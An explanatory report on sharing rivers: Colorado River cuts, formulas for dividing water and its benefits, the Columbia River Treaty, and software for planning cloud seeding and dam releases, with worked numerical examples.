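Stored water hid the problem for two decades. After a record-low snowpack in the winter of 2025–26, the combined storage of the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, was the lowest since before Lake Powell began filling in 1963, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). In April the federal government moved to cut the year's release from Lake Powell to Lake Mead from 7.48 to 6 million acre-feet, and to send extra water down to Lake Powell from a reservoir in Wyoming, Energy Central reported. The bureau could release the water kept in Lake Powell to the Lower Basin later, but if the drought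 continues, it may never do so.

The Colorado's main operating rules, which date from 2007 and 2019, expire at the end of 2026. *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* (Bolster, 2026) reports that the states repeatedly missed deadlines to agree on new ones. On 21 August the federal government issued its own rules for 2027 and 2028, which cut the Lower Basin's supply by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet (27 percent of its normal share), California 440,000 (10 percent) and Nevada 50,000 (17 percent). Cuts made strictly by legal priority would have spared California, because in 1968 Congress ranked Arizona's main canal behind California's share. *Interior sets 1.25M-acre-foot Colorado River cut for Lower Basin* (Quintero, 2026) notes that the upper states face no mandatory cuts.

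The Lower Basin states had themselves proposed a cut of that size. The ten-year framework behind the new rules allows larger shortages, of up to 3 million acre-feet, according to Holland & Hart's *Interior Releases Colorado River ROD and Inaugural Guidelines* (2026). Nevada sued in August, and Arizona asked to join the case on 16 October, according to Casanova's *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan* (2026). In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond, according to Klepp's *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* (2026). Anne Castle, a former chair of the Upper Colorado River Commission, says in KUER's *‘Everybody loses’ if Colordao River compact heads to Supreme Court, experts say* (2026) that leaving such decisions to nine judges who know little about the river is "very risky business".

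### What an automated operator could be told to do

The new rules for Lake Powell are already close to a computer program. Under the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), operators start each August from a median forecast of the lake's level. If the forecast for 1 October is 3,565 feet above sea level or higher, they test a release of 8.23 million acre-feet for the coming year, then 8.0 and then 7.5, and choose the first that keeps the lake above 3,510 feet. If the forecast is lower, they start with a smaller release. They revise the figure every month from October to April and can cut it to 6 million. If the forecast falls below 3,500 feet, officials decide instead. They must consult the states and tribes, and they cannot cut the release below 5 million acre-feet.

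Software could follow all of these rules, and it is clear when it must hand the decision back to people. But the release is set to protect the dam and the lake's level, without regard to what farms and cities in Arizona need that year. The Lower Basin gets whatever remains after Lake Powell is safe, a reversal of the compact, which left the upper states with the remainder after a fixed delivery. Any rule that guarantees a fixed amount to one party, or a fixed level to one lake, makes someone else bear the shortage in a drought, and an optimizer would follow such a rule exactly, however bad the year.

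Shares spread a drought more evenly than fixed deliveries, but they are harder to check. One gauge at the border can verify a fixed delivery, while a share requires figures from inside the upstream country. Suppose Ethiopia may keep a tenth of the Blue Nile, and the river carries 49 billion cubic metres but the operator reports 40. On the reported figure, Ethiopia may keep 4 and owes 36 at the border, but it could keep 13 and the gauge would still show 36. Satellite measurements of the reservoir would expose a gap that large, but perhaps not a small one. Regions that want to divide a river by shares should therefore first agree on whose measurements count. Agreed data won't be enough, since the Colorado states all have the same federal forecasts and still couldn't agree.

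Rules on timing may be easier to negotiate, because the upstream side often loses little by following them. An operator could be required to release a minimum amount in the planting season, limit how fast the flow changes from one day to the next, and publish its plans a week ahead. These rules would have given Sudan's waterworks warning in July 2020 without stopping Ethiopia from filling its reservoir. They also prevent a capable optimizer from meeting a fixed annual total while releasing the water at times that harm the downstream side.

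None of these rules binds the government that owns the software. If a program had been running India's dams on the Chenab within the treaty's limits in April 2025, India could have removed the limits the same day. The same is true of release policies that software learns for itself, such as those researchers have trained for the Nile. A gauge that India couldn't switch off would have protected Pakistan better, because it would at least have shown the change as it happened.

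## Formulas for dividing a river's water and benefits

The Nile and Colorado agreements divide water. Users can often benefit more by sending the water where it is worth most and sharing the gain through transfer payments, but they then need a rule for setting the payments.

### What each group could get alone

Ambec and Sprumont (2002), in *Sharing a river*, proposed a rule for these payments that much of the later work builds on. Their users, which could be countries or cities, sit in a line along a river, numbered from the source down. A flow e_i enters the river in user i's territory. The user consumes x_i, which brings it a benefit b_i(x_i) in money, and each further unit is worth less to it than the one before. The user also receives a payment t_i, which is negative if it pays. Its welfare is

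u_i = b_i(x_i) + t_i

The payments add up to zero, so total welfare is the sum of the benefits. Water can't flow uphill, so upstream users can't consume more than has entered the river up to their location.

A *coalition* is any group of users who act together. It can secure the welfare its members get from sharing the water they control, while outsiders take whatever water reaches them. For instance, users 1 and 3 can't trade water without user 2, who would take it on the way.

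Ambec and Sprumont then set two limits on what a coalition should get. It should get at least what it could secure alone, or it would have a reason to leave. Economists call the set of divisions that meet this lower bound the *core*. For fairness, Ambec and Sprumont also require that a coalition get no more than it could if nobody else used the river. The lower bound reflects the doctrine of territorial sovereignty, and the upper bound that of territorial integrity.

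Only one division satisfies both. The first k users, counting from the source, have nobody upstream of them, so they control the same water whether or not anyone lives downstream, and their lower and upper bounds are equal. User 1 must therefore get exactly what it could secure alone, users 1 and 2 together exactly what they could secure as a pair, and so on down the river. Each user thus gets the value it adds to the group upstream of it.

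### An example with two users

Suppose 10 units of water enter the river upstream and none downstream. The benefit of using x units is 10x − x²/2 upstream and 14x − x²/2 downstream. One more unit is then worth 10 − x upstream and 14 − x downstream. The total benefit is highest when these two values are equal, at 3 units upstream and 7 downstream. The benefits are then 25.5 and 73.5, or 99 in total.

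If the upstream user acted alone, it would take all 10 units and get a benefit of 50, and the downstream user would get nothing. Ambec and Sprumont's rule therefore gives the upstream user 50 of the total benefit of 99 and the downstream user the remaining 49. The upstream user gets only 25.5 from the 3 units it keeps, so the downstream user pays it 24.5.

If the downstream user were entitled to the whole flow, it could get 90 by using all of it. The upstream user would get the 9 that its participation adds and would have to pay 16.5 for its 3 units.

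The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages the value each user adds over every order in which the users could join. If the upstream user joins first, it adds 50 and the downstream user adds 49. If the downstream user joins first, it adds nothing and the upstream user adds 99. The averages are 74.5 for the upstream user and 24.5 for the downstream user.

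| Rule | Water, upstream and downstream | Welfare upstream | Welfare downstream | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambec and Sprumont | 3 and 7 | 50 | 49 | 24.5 to upstream |
| Whole flow belongs downstream | 3 and 7 | 9 | 90 | 16.5 to downstream |
| Shapley value | 3 and 7 | 74.5 | 24.5 | 49 to upstream |

The best use of the water is the same under all three rules, as the Coase theorem implies. An optimizer could therefore find the split of 3 and 7 before anyone had settled who owns the river, but it couldn't calculate the payment until then.

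Under Ambec and Sprumont's rule, the upstream user gets 50 with or without a deal, so it has no reason to either refuse or agree. Its neighbour gets the entire gain of 49. The Shapley value splits that gain equally, but this gives the upstream user more than it could get if it had the river to itself, which violates the upper bound. Whether this is unfair is debatable, since sellers in ordinary markets routinely profit from their customers' needs.

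The rule works the same way for longer rivers. Suppose a third user further downstream, with no inflow of its own, gets a benefit of 13x − x²/2 from x units of water. The best split becomes 1, 5 and 4 units, with a total benefit of 111. The first two users still get 50 and 49, and the third gets the 12 it adds to the total.

In these examples user 2, in the middle, would take any water that reached it. If user 2 could have enough, it might let some water pass, so what users 1 and 3 can secure depends on user 2's choice. Ambec and Ehlers (2008), in *Sharing a river among satiable agents*, found that the same rule is still the only fair and stable one if the users outside a coalition don't cooperate with each other. If they do cooperate, there may be no division that every coalition would accept.

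### Dividing rights from inflows alone

Applying Ambec and Sprumont's rule requires knowing what water is worth to every user. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero avoid this by dividing only the rights to the water, using only the inflows and the order of the users along the river. The users can then trade. If a rule gave each of the two users in the example 5 units, the upstream user could sell 2 of them for between 12 and 16, which would again leave 3 units upstream and 7 downstream.

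Instead of arguing for a formula directly, they start from *axioms*, general properties that a rule should have, and prove which formulas satisfy them. Their main results in 2024 share three axioms:

- *Scale invariance:* if every inflow doubles, every user's right doubles.
- *Upstream invariance:* a change in one user's inflow doesn't affect the users above it.
- *Downstream impartiality:* when an inflow rises, users below it who have equal inflows gain equally.

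Under any rule with these properties, each user keeps some share of its own inflow and passes the rest in equal parts to everyone downstream. A fourth axiom narrows the choice. One candidate, called balance, requires that when all the water enters at a single point, the user there gets as much as the average user below. The only rule that satisfies it divides each inflow equally among its owner and everyone downstream. Another candidate compares the most upstream user with any inflow on each of two rivers, and requires these users to get the same amount if their inflows are the same. Under this axiom, every user but the last keeps the same share, λ, of its own inflow. Sovereignty corresponds to λ = 1, and the paper's version of the integrity doctrine corresponds to λ = 0.

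For inflows of 50, 30, 10 and 10, the formulas give:

| Rule | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything (λ = 1) | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep half (λ = 1/2) | 25 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 30.8 |
| Split each inflow equally | 12.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Pass everything on (λ = 0) | 0 | 16.7 | 31.7 | 51.7 |

The axioms have questionable consequences that are easy to miss. Under scale invariance, for example, a drought that halves every inflow halves both a city's right to drinking water and a cotton farm's right to irrigate. None of these formulas accounts for population or need.

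In a follow-up, *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers*, Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2026) study rules under which each user keeps a fixed share of all the water that reaches it, including what others have passed on. These rules would probably be easier to automate, since an operator would need to know only how much water is available in its own stretch of river.

### What the formulas suggest about the Nile

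The 2024 comparison with actual water use on the Nile left out Ethiopia. The best-fitting λ was 0.068, equivalent to each country upstream of Egypt keeping about 7 percent of its own inflow. By the paper's standard, a country's use is legitimate if it lies between the amounts the sovereignty and integrity rules would give it. Uganda and South Sudan used far less than either amount.

The 2026 paper includes Ethiopia. The table below is in cubic kilometres a year, and Martínez and Moreno-Ternero scaled its water-use figures down to match the total inflow.

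| Country | Inflow | Use | Keep half of what arrives | Split each inflow equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 16.8 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Uganda | 16.2 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| South Sudan | 17.6 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| Ethiopia | 52.6 | 9.0 | 26.3 | 17.5 |
| Sudan | 0.7 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 31.2 |
| Egypt | 0 | 66.4 | 21.0 | 31.2 |

(The published table has 22 for Sudan's use and 11.53 for Ethiopia's equal split, but the paper's own data and formula give 23.0 and 17.5.)

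Martínez and Moreno-Ternero can reproduce the actual use exactly if Tanzania keeps 26 percent of the water that reaches it, Uganda 2, South Sudan 1, Ethiopia 17 and Sudan 26. With a separate percentage for each country, however, the formula can match any feasible division, so the exact match isn't evidence that the countries follow such a rule. A stricter test uses one percentage for all five. The closest fit is then about 17 percent, which is much nearer to passing everything on than to keeping everything.

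The figures for water use are national totals for fresh water, so Ethiopia's and Tanzania's include water from other rivers. Their shares of the Nile are probably smaller than these figures suggest. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero attribute the pattern to the Nile agreements, but the upstream countries also had little money for dams, and some get enough rain to need less irrigation than Egypt.

### When upstream use also does harm

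An upstream user can harm its neighbour by polluting the river or flooding the land below, as well as by taking water. Patel and Ramachandran describe how a downstream user's costs depend on the flow. When the river is low, pollution is concentrated and clean water is expensive to extract. The cost falls as the flow increases, then rises again once the river floods.

Pollution changes the best use of the water as well as the payments. Suppose each unit used upstream in the two-user example causes damage of 2 downstream. The best split moves from 3 units upstream and 7 downstream to 2 and 8, which is worth 94 after subtracting the damage. This split is best whether or not the upstream user must pay for the damage, but that rule changes how the 94 is shared. If the upstream user may pollute freely, it can secure 50 alone, which leaves 44 for its neighbour. If it must pay for the damage, it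 can secure only 32, which leaves 62.

A flood can make the downstream user want less water instead of more. Suppose 30 units arrive in a wet spring. The upstream user takes 10, and the other 20 flow to the downstream user. Under its benefit formula, 20 units are worth 80 to the downstream user, but 14 would be worth 98, so it would pay up to 18 for the upstream user to hold back 6 units.

A stable agreement can still exist when upstream users pollute. *Sewage Discharging in a Line* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) models firms that discharge sewage into a river, where it accumulates and gradually breaks down as it travels. The paper proves that the joint profit can always be divided so that no group of firms would gain by leaving.

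Users may also gain by merging. Suppose three users split a cleaning cost of 12 at the river's mouth equally, so each pays 4. If the two upstream users merge, the formula counts them as one, and together they pay 6 instead of 8. In *Collusion in the polluted river problem*, Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and Jané-Ballarín (2026) propose a rule that prevents this gain. It charges the three users 3, 3 and 6, in order from the source, so the upstream pair pays 6 whether or not it merges. This could matter for regional agents, because two water districts can easily put their dams under one program.

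### Hidden values and dry years

Ambec and Sprumont's rule takes the benefits as known, but in practice a program would often have to rely on what each region reports. The upstream user in the example can gain by exaggerating. Suppose it reports a benefit of 12x − x²/2 instead of 10x − x²/2. The program then assigns it 4 units and a payment of 30. Its true welfare rises from 50 to 62 and its neighbour's falls from 49 to 36. The total falls by only 1, so a check on total welfare might not reveal the lie.

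The downstream user has no reason to misreport if the upstream user is honest. Its welfare is the total minus 50, and a false report can only lower the total. Under the Shapley value, it would do better by understating its benefit, because its payment depends partly on how much it appears to gain. The choice of rule therefore also determines whose figures need checking.

A formula also can't guarantee that the users keep to the deal. Suppose the upstream user agrees to deliver 7 units for a total payment of 24.5, and the inflow then drops from 10 to 8. If the upstream user delivers, it keeps 1 unit and its welfare is 34, but if it breaks the contract and keeps all the water, its welfare is 48. Applying the rule again to the dry year would give the upstream user 2 units and the downstream user 6, with a payment of 30, so the downstream user would pay more for less water. A treaty could set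 a payment for each level of flow in advance, but a government would find it hard to defend a higher bill during a drought.

### The Columbia River Treaty

The United States has paid Canada for storing water since the 1960s. Under the *Columbia River Treaty*, ratified in 1964, Canada provides 15.5 million acre-feet of storage (about 19 cubic kilometres) behind three dams, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. The storage reduces floods downstream and lets American power plants generate more electricity. In return, Canada receives half of the extra generating potential, delivered as electricity. The United States also paid $64.4 million for 60 years of flood control, an arrangement that expired in September 2024, according to the Government of B.C.'s *Agreement in Principle*.

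An equal split of the extra power can divide the net gain unequally, because Canada pays for the storage. Suppose the extra power is worth 100 and the storage costs Canada 30, leaving aside flood control and the power the dams generate in Canada. Half of the extra power leaves Canada with 20 after costs and the United States with 50. The Shapley value would give each country 35. Ambec and Sprumont's rule would pay Canada just enough to cover its costs and leave the United States with 70. If the storage cost Canada 60, half of the extra power would leave it worse off than no treaty.

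The negotiators also dealt with the problem of hidden benefits. Article III of the treaty calculates Canada's share as if American plants made the most effective use of the improved flow, so the United States can't reduce what it owes by running its plants badly or by spilling water past the turbines to help young salmon. But the countries can disagree about the assumptions. Some people want Canada's share to reflect the actual power benefits, according to the *Columbia River Treaty Review*, a report for the US Congress. The Government of B.C. says that, depending on the assumptions, Canada's share under the original formulas could fall to zero by the end of the 2020s or continue at a lower level.

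All these formulas treat a country as one user. One of the Canadian reservoirs displaced about 2,000 people, but the money from selling the electricity goes into British Columbia's general budget. The treaty also puts no price on effects other than power and floods. In July 2024 the two countries reached a non-binding agreement to modernize the treaty. The United States would pay an extra $16.6 million a year for benefits such as irrigation, navigation and fisheries. It would pay another $37.6 million a year for flood control, for which Canada would reserve 3.6 million acre-feet instead of 8.95 million. Both payments would rise with inflation.

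The United States paused the talks in March 2025, as President Trump escalated a trade war with Canada and threatened its sovereignty (Baumhardt, *US pauses Columbia River water-sharing negotiations with Canada amid Trump threats*, 2025). The old treaty is still in force, and the utility BC Hydro was still responsible for implementing it in June 2026 (Government of B.C., *Columbia River Treaty*, 2026). Interim agreements secure Canada's share of the power until 2044, but they cover flood control for only three years from 2024. Unless the countries extend that part or agree on a new treaty, the United States will have to make effective use of its own reservoirs before it can call on Canada for more storage, and will then have to compensate Canada for its losses.

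Either country may end the treaty but must give ten years' notice, so a government that gave notice in March 2025 would have remained bound until 2035. In My Kootenay Now's *Canadians remain ready for United States’ return to Columbia River Treaty negotiations*, British Columbia's energy minister, Adrian Dix, argued that a Canadian withdrawal would have little effect on the current dispute and would mean "losses on both sides".

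## Software that plans weather interventions and dam releases

Treaties and formulas do not specify who decides each day how much water to release or which cloud to seed. Researchers have written programs that make or support these decisions, and each program's objective determines whose losses are included. The objectives of weather programs mostly cover rain in one place, while those of dam programs are broader but usually rest on the assumption that one designer controls all the dams.

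### How a program computes an intervention

A program that plans a weather intervention forecasts the weather, changes something in an early hour of the forecast, and runs the forecast again to measure the effect on rain. It then improves the change and repeats. Many programs choose each improvement using the *gradient*, which lists how much the rain would change if each value the program may alter rose slightly. Suppose that warming the air a little at one point would take 2 millimetres of rain from a city, and warming it at another point would add 1 millimetre. To reduce the city's rain, the program would warm the first point, cool the second, and compute a new gradient, because the effects change as the alterations add up.

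Much of this work comes from Japan, where the government's Moonshot research programme is looking for ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues, 2024) describes two main obstacles. Engineers have no practical way to intervene in the atmosphere, and any intervention would be tiny compared with the energy of the weather, so it would have to be very well targeted, which is the only part software can help with.

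Researchers test weather interventions in *control simulation experiments*, a framework that Miyoshi and Sun proposed in 2022. One computer run represents the real atmosphere. A second program receives only noisy observations of that run, makes forecasts from them and adds small pushes to steer it. Because the "real" atmosphere is simulated, the experimenters can run it again without the pushes to get an exact baseline.

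In *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method*, Sawada (2024) tested a way to reduce extremes in the Lorenz 96 model, a set of 40 chaotic equations that represent conditions at 40 places around a circle. The program observes 20 of the places and forecasts about a day ahead. If the forecast rises above 12, a level the model exceeds only about 0.1 percent of the time, the program treats 12 as if it were an observation from the next day. The statistical method forecasters use to fit a model to new observations then gives the small change today that would bring tomorrow's value close to 12. Small, local and occasional changes were enough to reduce the extremes.

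Sawada's program minimizes a combination of the size of the push and the distance from 12 at the threatened places. The rest of the circle is not included in that quantity. Sawada also assumes that society has already agreed to intervene when most forecasts show an extreme event within a day. For a storm near a border, reaching that agreement might well be harder than solving the mathematical problem.

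### Asking for a particular pattern of rain

Ohtsuka and colleagues took a different route, which replaces the repeated search with a table. They simulated a bubble of warm air rising through a vertical slice of atmosphere, 40 columns wide and 97 layers high. Then they altered the starting conditions at one grid point at a time and recorded how the rain changed in every column. Each run took 4 seconds, and all 3,880 of them took about four hours. The results form a *sensitivity matrix*, S, which predicts the change in rain, ΔY, from any small change in the starting conditions, ΔX:

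ΔY ≈ S × ΔX

The program then looks for the smallest ΔX that gives the rain the researchers want. This problem is *convex*, so a solver can't get stuck on a second-best answer, and solving it took only seconds. When Ohtsuka and colleagues asked for 90 percent of the original rain in every column and put the answer back into the full weather model, the model produced close to that amount. At 80 percent the match was somewhat worse, because the matrix is accurate only for small changes.

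The "smallest" intervention depends on how the program measures size. Suppose a unit of warming at point 1 reduces rainfall in district A by 4 millimetres and increases it in district B by 3, while a unit at point 2 reduces A's rainfall by 2 millimetres and doesn't affect B. The program has to reduce A's rainfall by 4 millimetres. If it minimizes the sum of the squared temperature changes, it warms point 1 by 0.8 units and point 2 by 0.4, and B gets an extra 2.4 millimetres. If it minimizes the plain sum, it warms only point 1, and B gets an extra 3. The second method tends to concentrate the work in a few places, which would suit an operator with few aircraft. Warming only point 2, by 2 units, would avoid any effect on B, but neither method would produce that plan because neither takes B's rainfall into account.

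In the actual experiment, the problem included every column, so any rain the program pushed from one column into the next still counted. A second test only capped the rain in each column at 90 percent of the original maximum, so rain could move freely between columns below the cap. The format could therefore protect a neighbouring region if the person who writes the constraints includes that region.

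### The GenCast experiment in detail

GenCast, the fast forecaster that Ueyama and colleagues used, starts from random noise and removes it in 20 steps to produce a plausible state of the atmosphere twelve hours ahead. After each step but the last, their program estimates the rain that would fall in the box over the following twelve hours, computes the gradient of that estimate and uses it to shift the partly denoised state towards less rain. The remaining steps pull the state back towards realistic weather. The intervention is the difference between the final state and the one GenCast would have produced without these shifts.

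The guidance scale is a number that sets how hard the program pushes. The table shows average results over the 219 events. Ueyama and colleagues fed the changes computed with GenCast into GraphCast, another machine-learning forecaster with a different design.

| Guidance | Rain cut in the box, GenCast | Rain cut in the box, GraphCast | Average change per cell outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31% | 15% | 0.003 mm |
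| 2,500 | 54% | 30% | 0.005 mm |
| 5,000 | 72% | 43% | 0.008 mm |
| 7,500 | 80% | 51% | 0.008 mm |
| 10,000 | 85% | 56% | 0.010 mm |

(The last column is for GenCast. The paper gives no unit for it, but its threshold for extreme rain, 0.067, makes sense only in metres.)

At guidance 5,000, the forecast rain in the box falls by 72 percent, and nearly all the grid points above the extreme-rain threshold drop below it. These reductions, like the extra rain in nearby regions, exist only in forecasts.

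The GraphCast results suggest that part of the benefit isn't real. At guidance 5,000, the cut shrinks from 72 percent in the original model to 43 percent in GraphCast. The cut from the older technique, which edits the atmosphere directly and was designed to fool forecasting models, shrinks from 95 to 48 percent. Any optimizer that works inside a model can exploit the model's errors as well as real weather, and it will probably find more of those errors the harder it searches. The rise in neighbouring rain also appeared in GraphCast, which makes it a little more credible. But both models learned from reconstructions of past weather and may share errors, so a physics-based model would be a better test. Ueyama and colleagues warn that the changes might quickly die away in such a model if they don't fit the balance of forces in the air.

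Two other choices make the results look more useful than they would be in practice. The researchers dropped events that GenCast had failed to forecast, which a real operator would have no chance to prevent. They also let the program alter temperature and wind without considering what machine could do it. Cooling the lowest kilometre of air in a single grid cell near Japan by 0.1 °C would mean removing about 10¹⁵ joules of heat, roughly two weeks' output from a large power station. They did leave humidity unchanged, reasoning that operators would work over open ocean, where the sea would replace any moisture removed.

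### How a global average can hide the neighbours

Ueyama and colleagues don't discuss how much their global average of side effects could conceal, but this is easy to work out by counting grid cells.

A one-degree grid divides the globe into about 65,000 cells. The box covers 25 of them, and a ring three cells wide around it covers 96. If an extra 50 millimetres of rain fell on every cell in the ring, the average change outside the box would be 0.07 millimetres. Anyone who saw only that average would conclude that the intervention had no significant side effects.

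The reported average change is much lower, about 0.008 millimetres at guidance 5,000. If all of it fell within the ring, it would come to 5.5 millimetres per cell. A typical event therefore can't have brought a 50-millimetre flood across the whole ring, but it could still have brought 50 millimetres to ten of the cells, and a few of the 219 events could have been far worse.

The paper's other error measure, the *root mean square error*, allows a better guess. It gives more weight to large changes, so comparing it with the plain average shows how concentrated the changes are. Suppose the rain changes by the same amount, m, in n cells out of N and doesn't change anywhere else. Then

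average error = m × n/N

root mean square error = m × √(n/N)

With the two reported values, 0.0081 and 0.26 millimetres, these equations give m ≈ 8 millimetres and n ≈ 64 cells. These are rough estimates, because real changes vary in size and the published values are averages over many events. Even so, the change is clearly concentrated in a small number of cells rather than spread faintly over the planet. The other guidance settings give about 48 to 65 cells, whereas the older technique gives almost 5,000. The equations don't give the locations of the 64 cells, but the maps suggest that many lie next to the box.

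Neither measure shows whether the 8 millimetres were gained or lost. If the undisturbed forecast averaged 40 millimetres in the box, the intervention at guidance 5,000 would remove 29 millimetres from each of 25 cells, or about 720 millimetres in total, and the changes outside the box would total about 530 millimetres. If a millimetre of flood rain does equal harm everywhere, the spillover coefficient could be anywhere from 0.7, if all the outside change was extra rain, to −0.7, if it was all less rain.

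Ueyama and colleagues also compared where extreme rain occurred with and without the intervention, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. At guidance 5,000 the score was between 0.96 and 0.97, so extreme rain appeared or disappeared somewhere outside the box. The score again covers the whole globe outside the box, so storms thousands of kilometres away, which the intervention barely affects, help keep it high. Neighbours would learn far more from a signed total for the ring, which could be calculated from numbers the program already computes.

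### Timing a seeding flight

The software that has guided an actual aircraft helps people on the ground find a cloud worth seeding before the cloud disappears. It doesn't compute how to change the weather. *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations* (Kotsuki, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in flights over Toyama Bay, Japan, in January 2026, which were also part of the Moonshot programme.

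A satellite photographs the area every two and a half minutes. The system marks clouds whose cold tops are getting colder, a sign of growth, and uses two infrared channels to pick out the thick ones. A radar that scans every minute then shows whether a marked cloud is producing rain or snow. The ground team decides and tells the crew by satellite phone, because the aircraft has no internet connection.

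On 13 January a suitable cloud formed at about 11:00. It appeared on the team's screen at 11:05, after the usual delay in receiving satellite images, and the aircraft started seeding at 11:15. The cloud began to break up at about 11:20. If the team had spotted it ten minutes later, it would have been almost gone when the aircraft arrived.

The crew released only 30 kilograms of dry ice, and Kotsuki and colleagues don't attribute any later change in the cloud to the seeding. The test therefore succeeded at aiming but did not demonstrate weather control.

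The system doesn't predict how much rain will fall anywhere, so it has no objective that could include anyone's losses. To deal with possible harm, people chose a site where any effects would mostly drift over the sea, and ran two weather models beforehand, which indicated that so little dry ice was unlikely to change the snowfall much. They also held two public briefings, published their conditions for going ahead or cancelling, and posted a short account on the day of each flight, the kind of record that Kazakhstan's neighbours lacked.

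This may become harder as the experiments grow. Kotsuki and colleagues want to add AI forecasts of how individual clouds develop, and to test larger releases that might suppress or redistribute heavy rain. A system that predicts where the redistributed rain will go would need a rule for comparing one place with another, which the ground team currently lacks.

### One program for all the dams on the Nile

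Designers of dam software have had to consider that comparison from the start, because it is clear who is downstream. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated Nile to test learning programs. Each month for 20 simulated years, a program receives the month and the amount of water behind four dams, then sets the percentage to release from each. The dams are Ethiopia's Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Sudan's Roseires and Sennar, and Egypt's High Aswan Dam.

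Instead of a single reward the program receives four:

- how far irrigation in Egypt falls short of demand
- how far irrigation in Sudan falls short of demand
- whether the lake at Aswan stays high enough to generate power
- how much electricity Ethiopia's dam generates

The four rewards cover losses in all three countries, but unevenly, since two are for Egypt. None covers flood damage in Sudan, which was an issue in the 2025 dispute.

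Nobody sets weights in advance. The program returns a collection of policies for governments to choose from, ideally the *Pareto set*, which contains every policy that can't be improved for one objective without making another worse. But some methods find only the policies that are best under some fixed set of weights, which can leave out the compromises. Suppose three policies score 10 for Egypt and 0 for Ethiopia, 4 for each, and 0 for Egypt and 10 for Ethiopia. Under any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme policies scores at least 5 and the middle one scores 4. A program that maximises weighted sums will therefore never return the middle policy, even though it is the only one that both governments might accept.

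Osika and colleagues compared three learning methods with an evolutionary search, a standard tool in water management that repeatedly varies a set of policies and keeps the best. They measured the range of outcomes that each method's policies could match or beat. The evolutionary search scored 100 percent, GPI-LS, the best learning method, scored 68 percent, and PCN scored 10 percent. CAPQL scored about 1 percent based on the values in the results table, although the paper's text gives 10 to 11 percent. The evolutionary search also found 327 policies on average, compared with 51 or fewer for the learning methods.

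The learning methods may have had less training than the evolutionary search. They trained for 200,000 monthly steps, or 833 runs of 20 years, while the search used 20,000 evaluations. If each evaluation was a full 20-year run, the search used 24 times as much simulated time. The researchers say they chose both numbers by watching when the results stopped improving, so more training might not have helped much.

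On the Nile, the larger obstacle to using the program is political. The program is a *coordinator*, a single agent that acts for all users at once, and it opens gates in three countries that can't agree on sharing operating data. It can show their governments which compromises are possible, but they would have to agree on one before letting it run the dams.

### Reservoirs that each decide for themselves

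Another approach gives each reservoir its own agent. Fu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence*, based theirs on starlings, which fly in large, orderly flocks although each bird responds only to those nearby. In their system, MurmuRL, reservoir i learns to maximize

Rᵢ − 0.2 × alignment − 0.1 × separation − 0.3 × cohesion

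Rᵢ is the reservoir's own reward, which falls when its water level is too high or too low, or when water is wasted. The alignment penalty grows as the reservoir's release moves further from the average of its neighbours' releases, and the separation penalty grows if the releases become too similar. The cohesion penalty applies when the reservoir and its neighbours together miss a target flow for river life. The researchers set the three weights themselves.

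Fu and colleagues state the overall goal as a joint objective, the sum of all the reservoirs' rewards. But the formula that each agent maximizes includes only how the neighbours' releases compare with its own and how much water flows in total, not whether a neighbour has a flood or a drought. If every reservoir upstream holds back water in a dry spell, one more that does the same gets a perfect alignment score, and only the other two penalties discourage this.

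In preliminary tests on an artificial grid of reservoirs, MurmuRL's final performance was 8.8 percent higher than that of centralized approaches, and it used 27 percent less computing. Fu and colleagues also emphasize the variety of strategies that the starling rules produce. On a grid of 10,000 reservoirs, the rules produced 947 distinct clusters, compared with 59 for simple averaging. The number of clusters measures how differently the reservoirs behave, but not whether any of them has enough water.

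A successor, *MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026), uses records from real river systems, including 25 large reservoirs in California's Central Valley. Its objective combines flood safety, water supply, river life and operating cost across all the reservoirs. The supply score adds up the fraction of demand that each reservoir meets, so every reservoir counts equally whatever its size. If one district needs 100 units of water, another needs 10, and only 100 are available, giving all 100 to the large district scores 1. Giving 90 to the large district and 10 to the small one scores 1.9. This may be fair to small communities, but using this fraction is a political choice. The designers also choose how much a flood counts at each reservoir, with more weight for populated areas.

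In MARLIN, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, adjusts the weights on the starling rules. It reads weather alerts, official notices and reports from water users, then picks weights from templates the researchers wrote in advance. In California's dry season, alignment gets 0.6, separation 0.1 and cohesion 0.3. After a chemical spill, separation rises to 0.8 and the other two fall to 0.1, so that the reservoirs act more independently and spread less of the pollution. The language model therefore controls how closely the reservoirs coordinate, within limits that people have set, but it does not decide whose losses count. Its sources can include social media posts, so a false report of a spill might make the reservoirs stop coordinating.

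In simulations of 2024 with a drought in the east and a flood risk in the west, MARLIN met 94 percent of demand in the dry region, compared with 68 percent for the baseline. It prevented flooding in the wet region 97 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the baseline. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that few water managers have evaluated the system.

MARLIN's developers argue for separate agents partly because central planning becomes too slow as networks grow. Their timings show that this hardly matters for most shared rivers. The central planner needed 0.4 seconds per decision with 100 reservoirs and 50 seconds with 1,000, but the simulated Nile has four dams and one decision a month. Countries keep separate control of their dams because they distrust each other and don't want to give up power. MARLIN doesn't overcome these obstacles, because its agents act separately once running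 but train together on pooled information, under rules from one design team.

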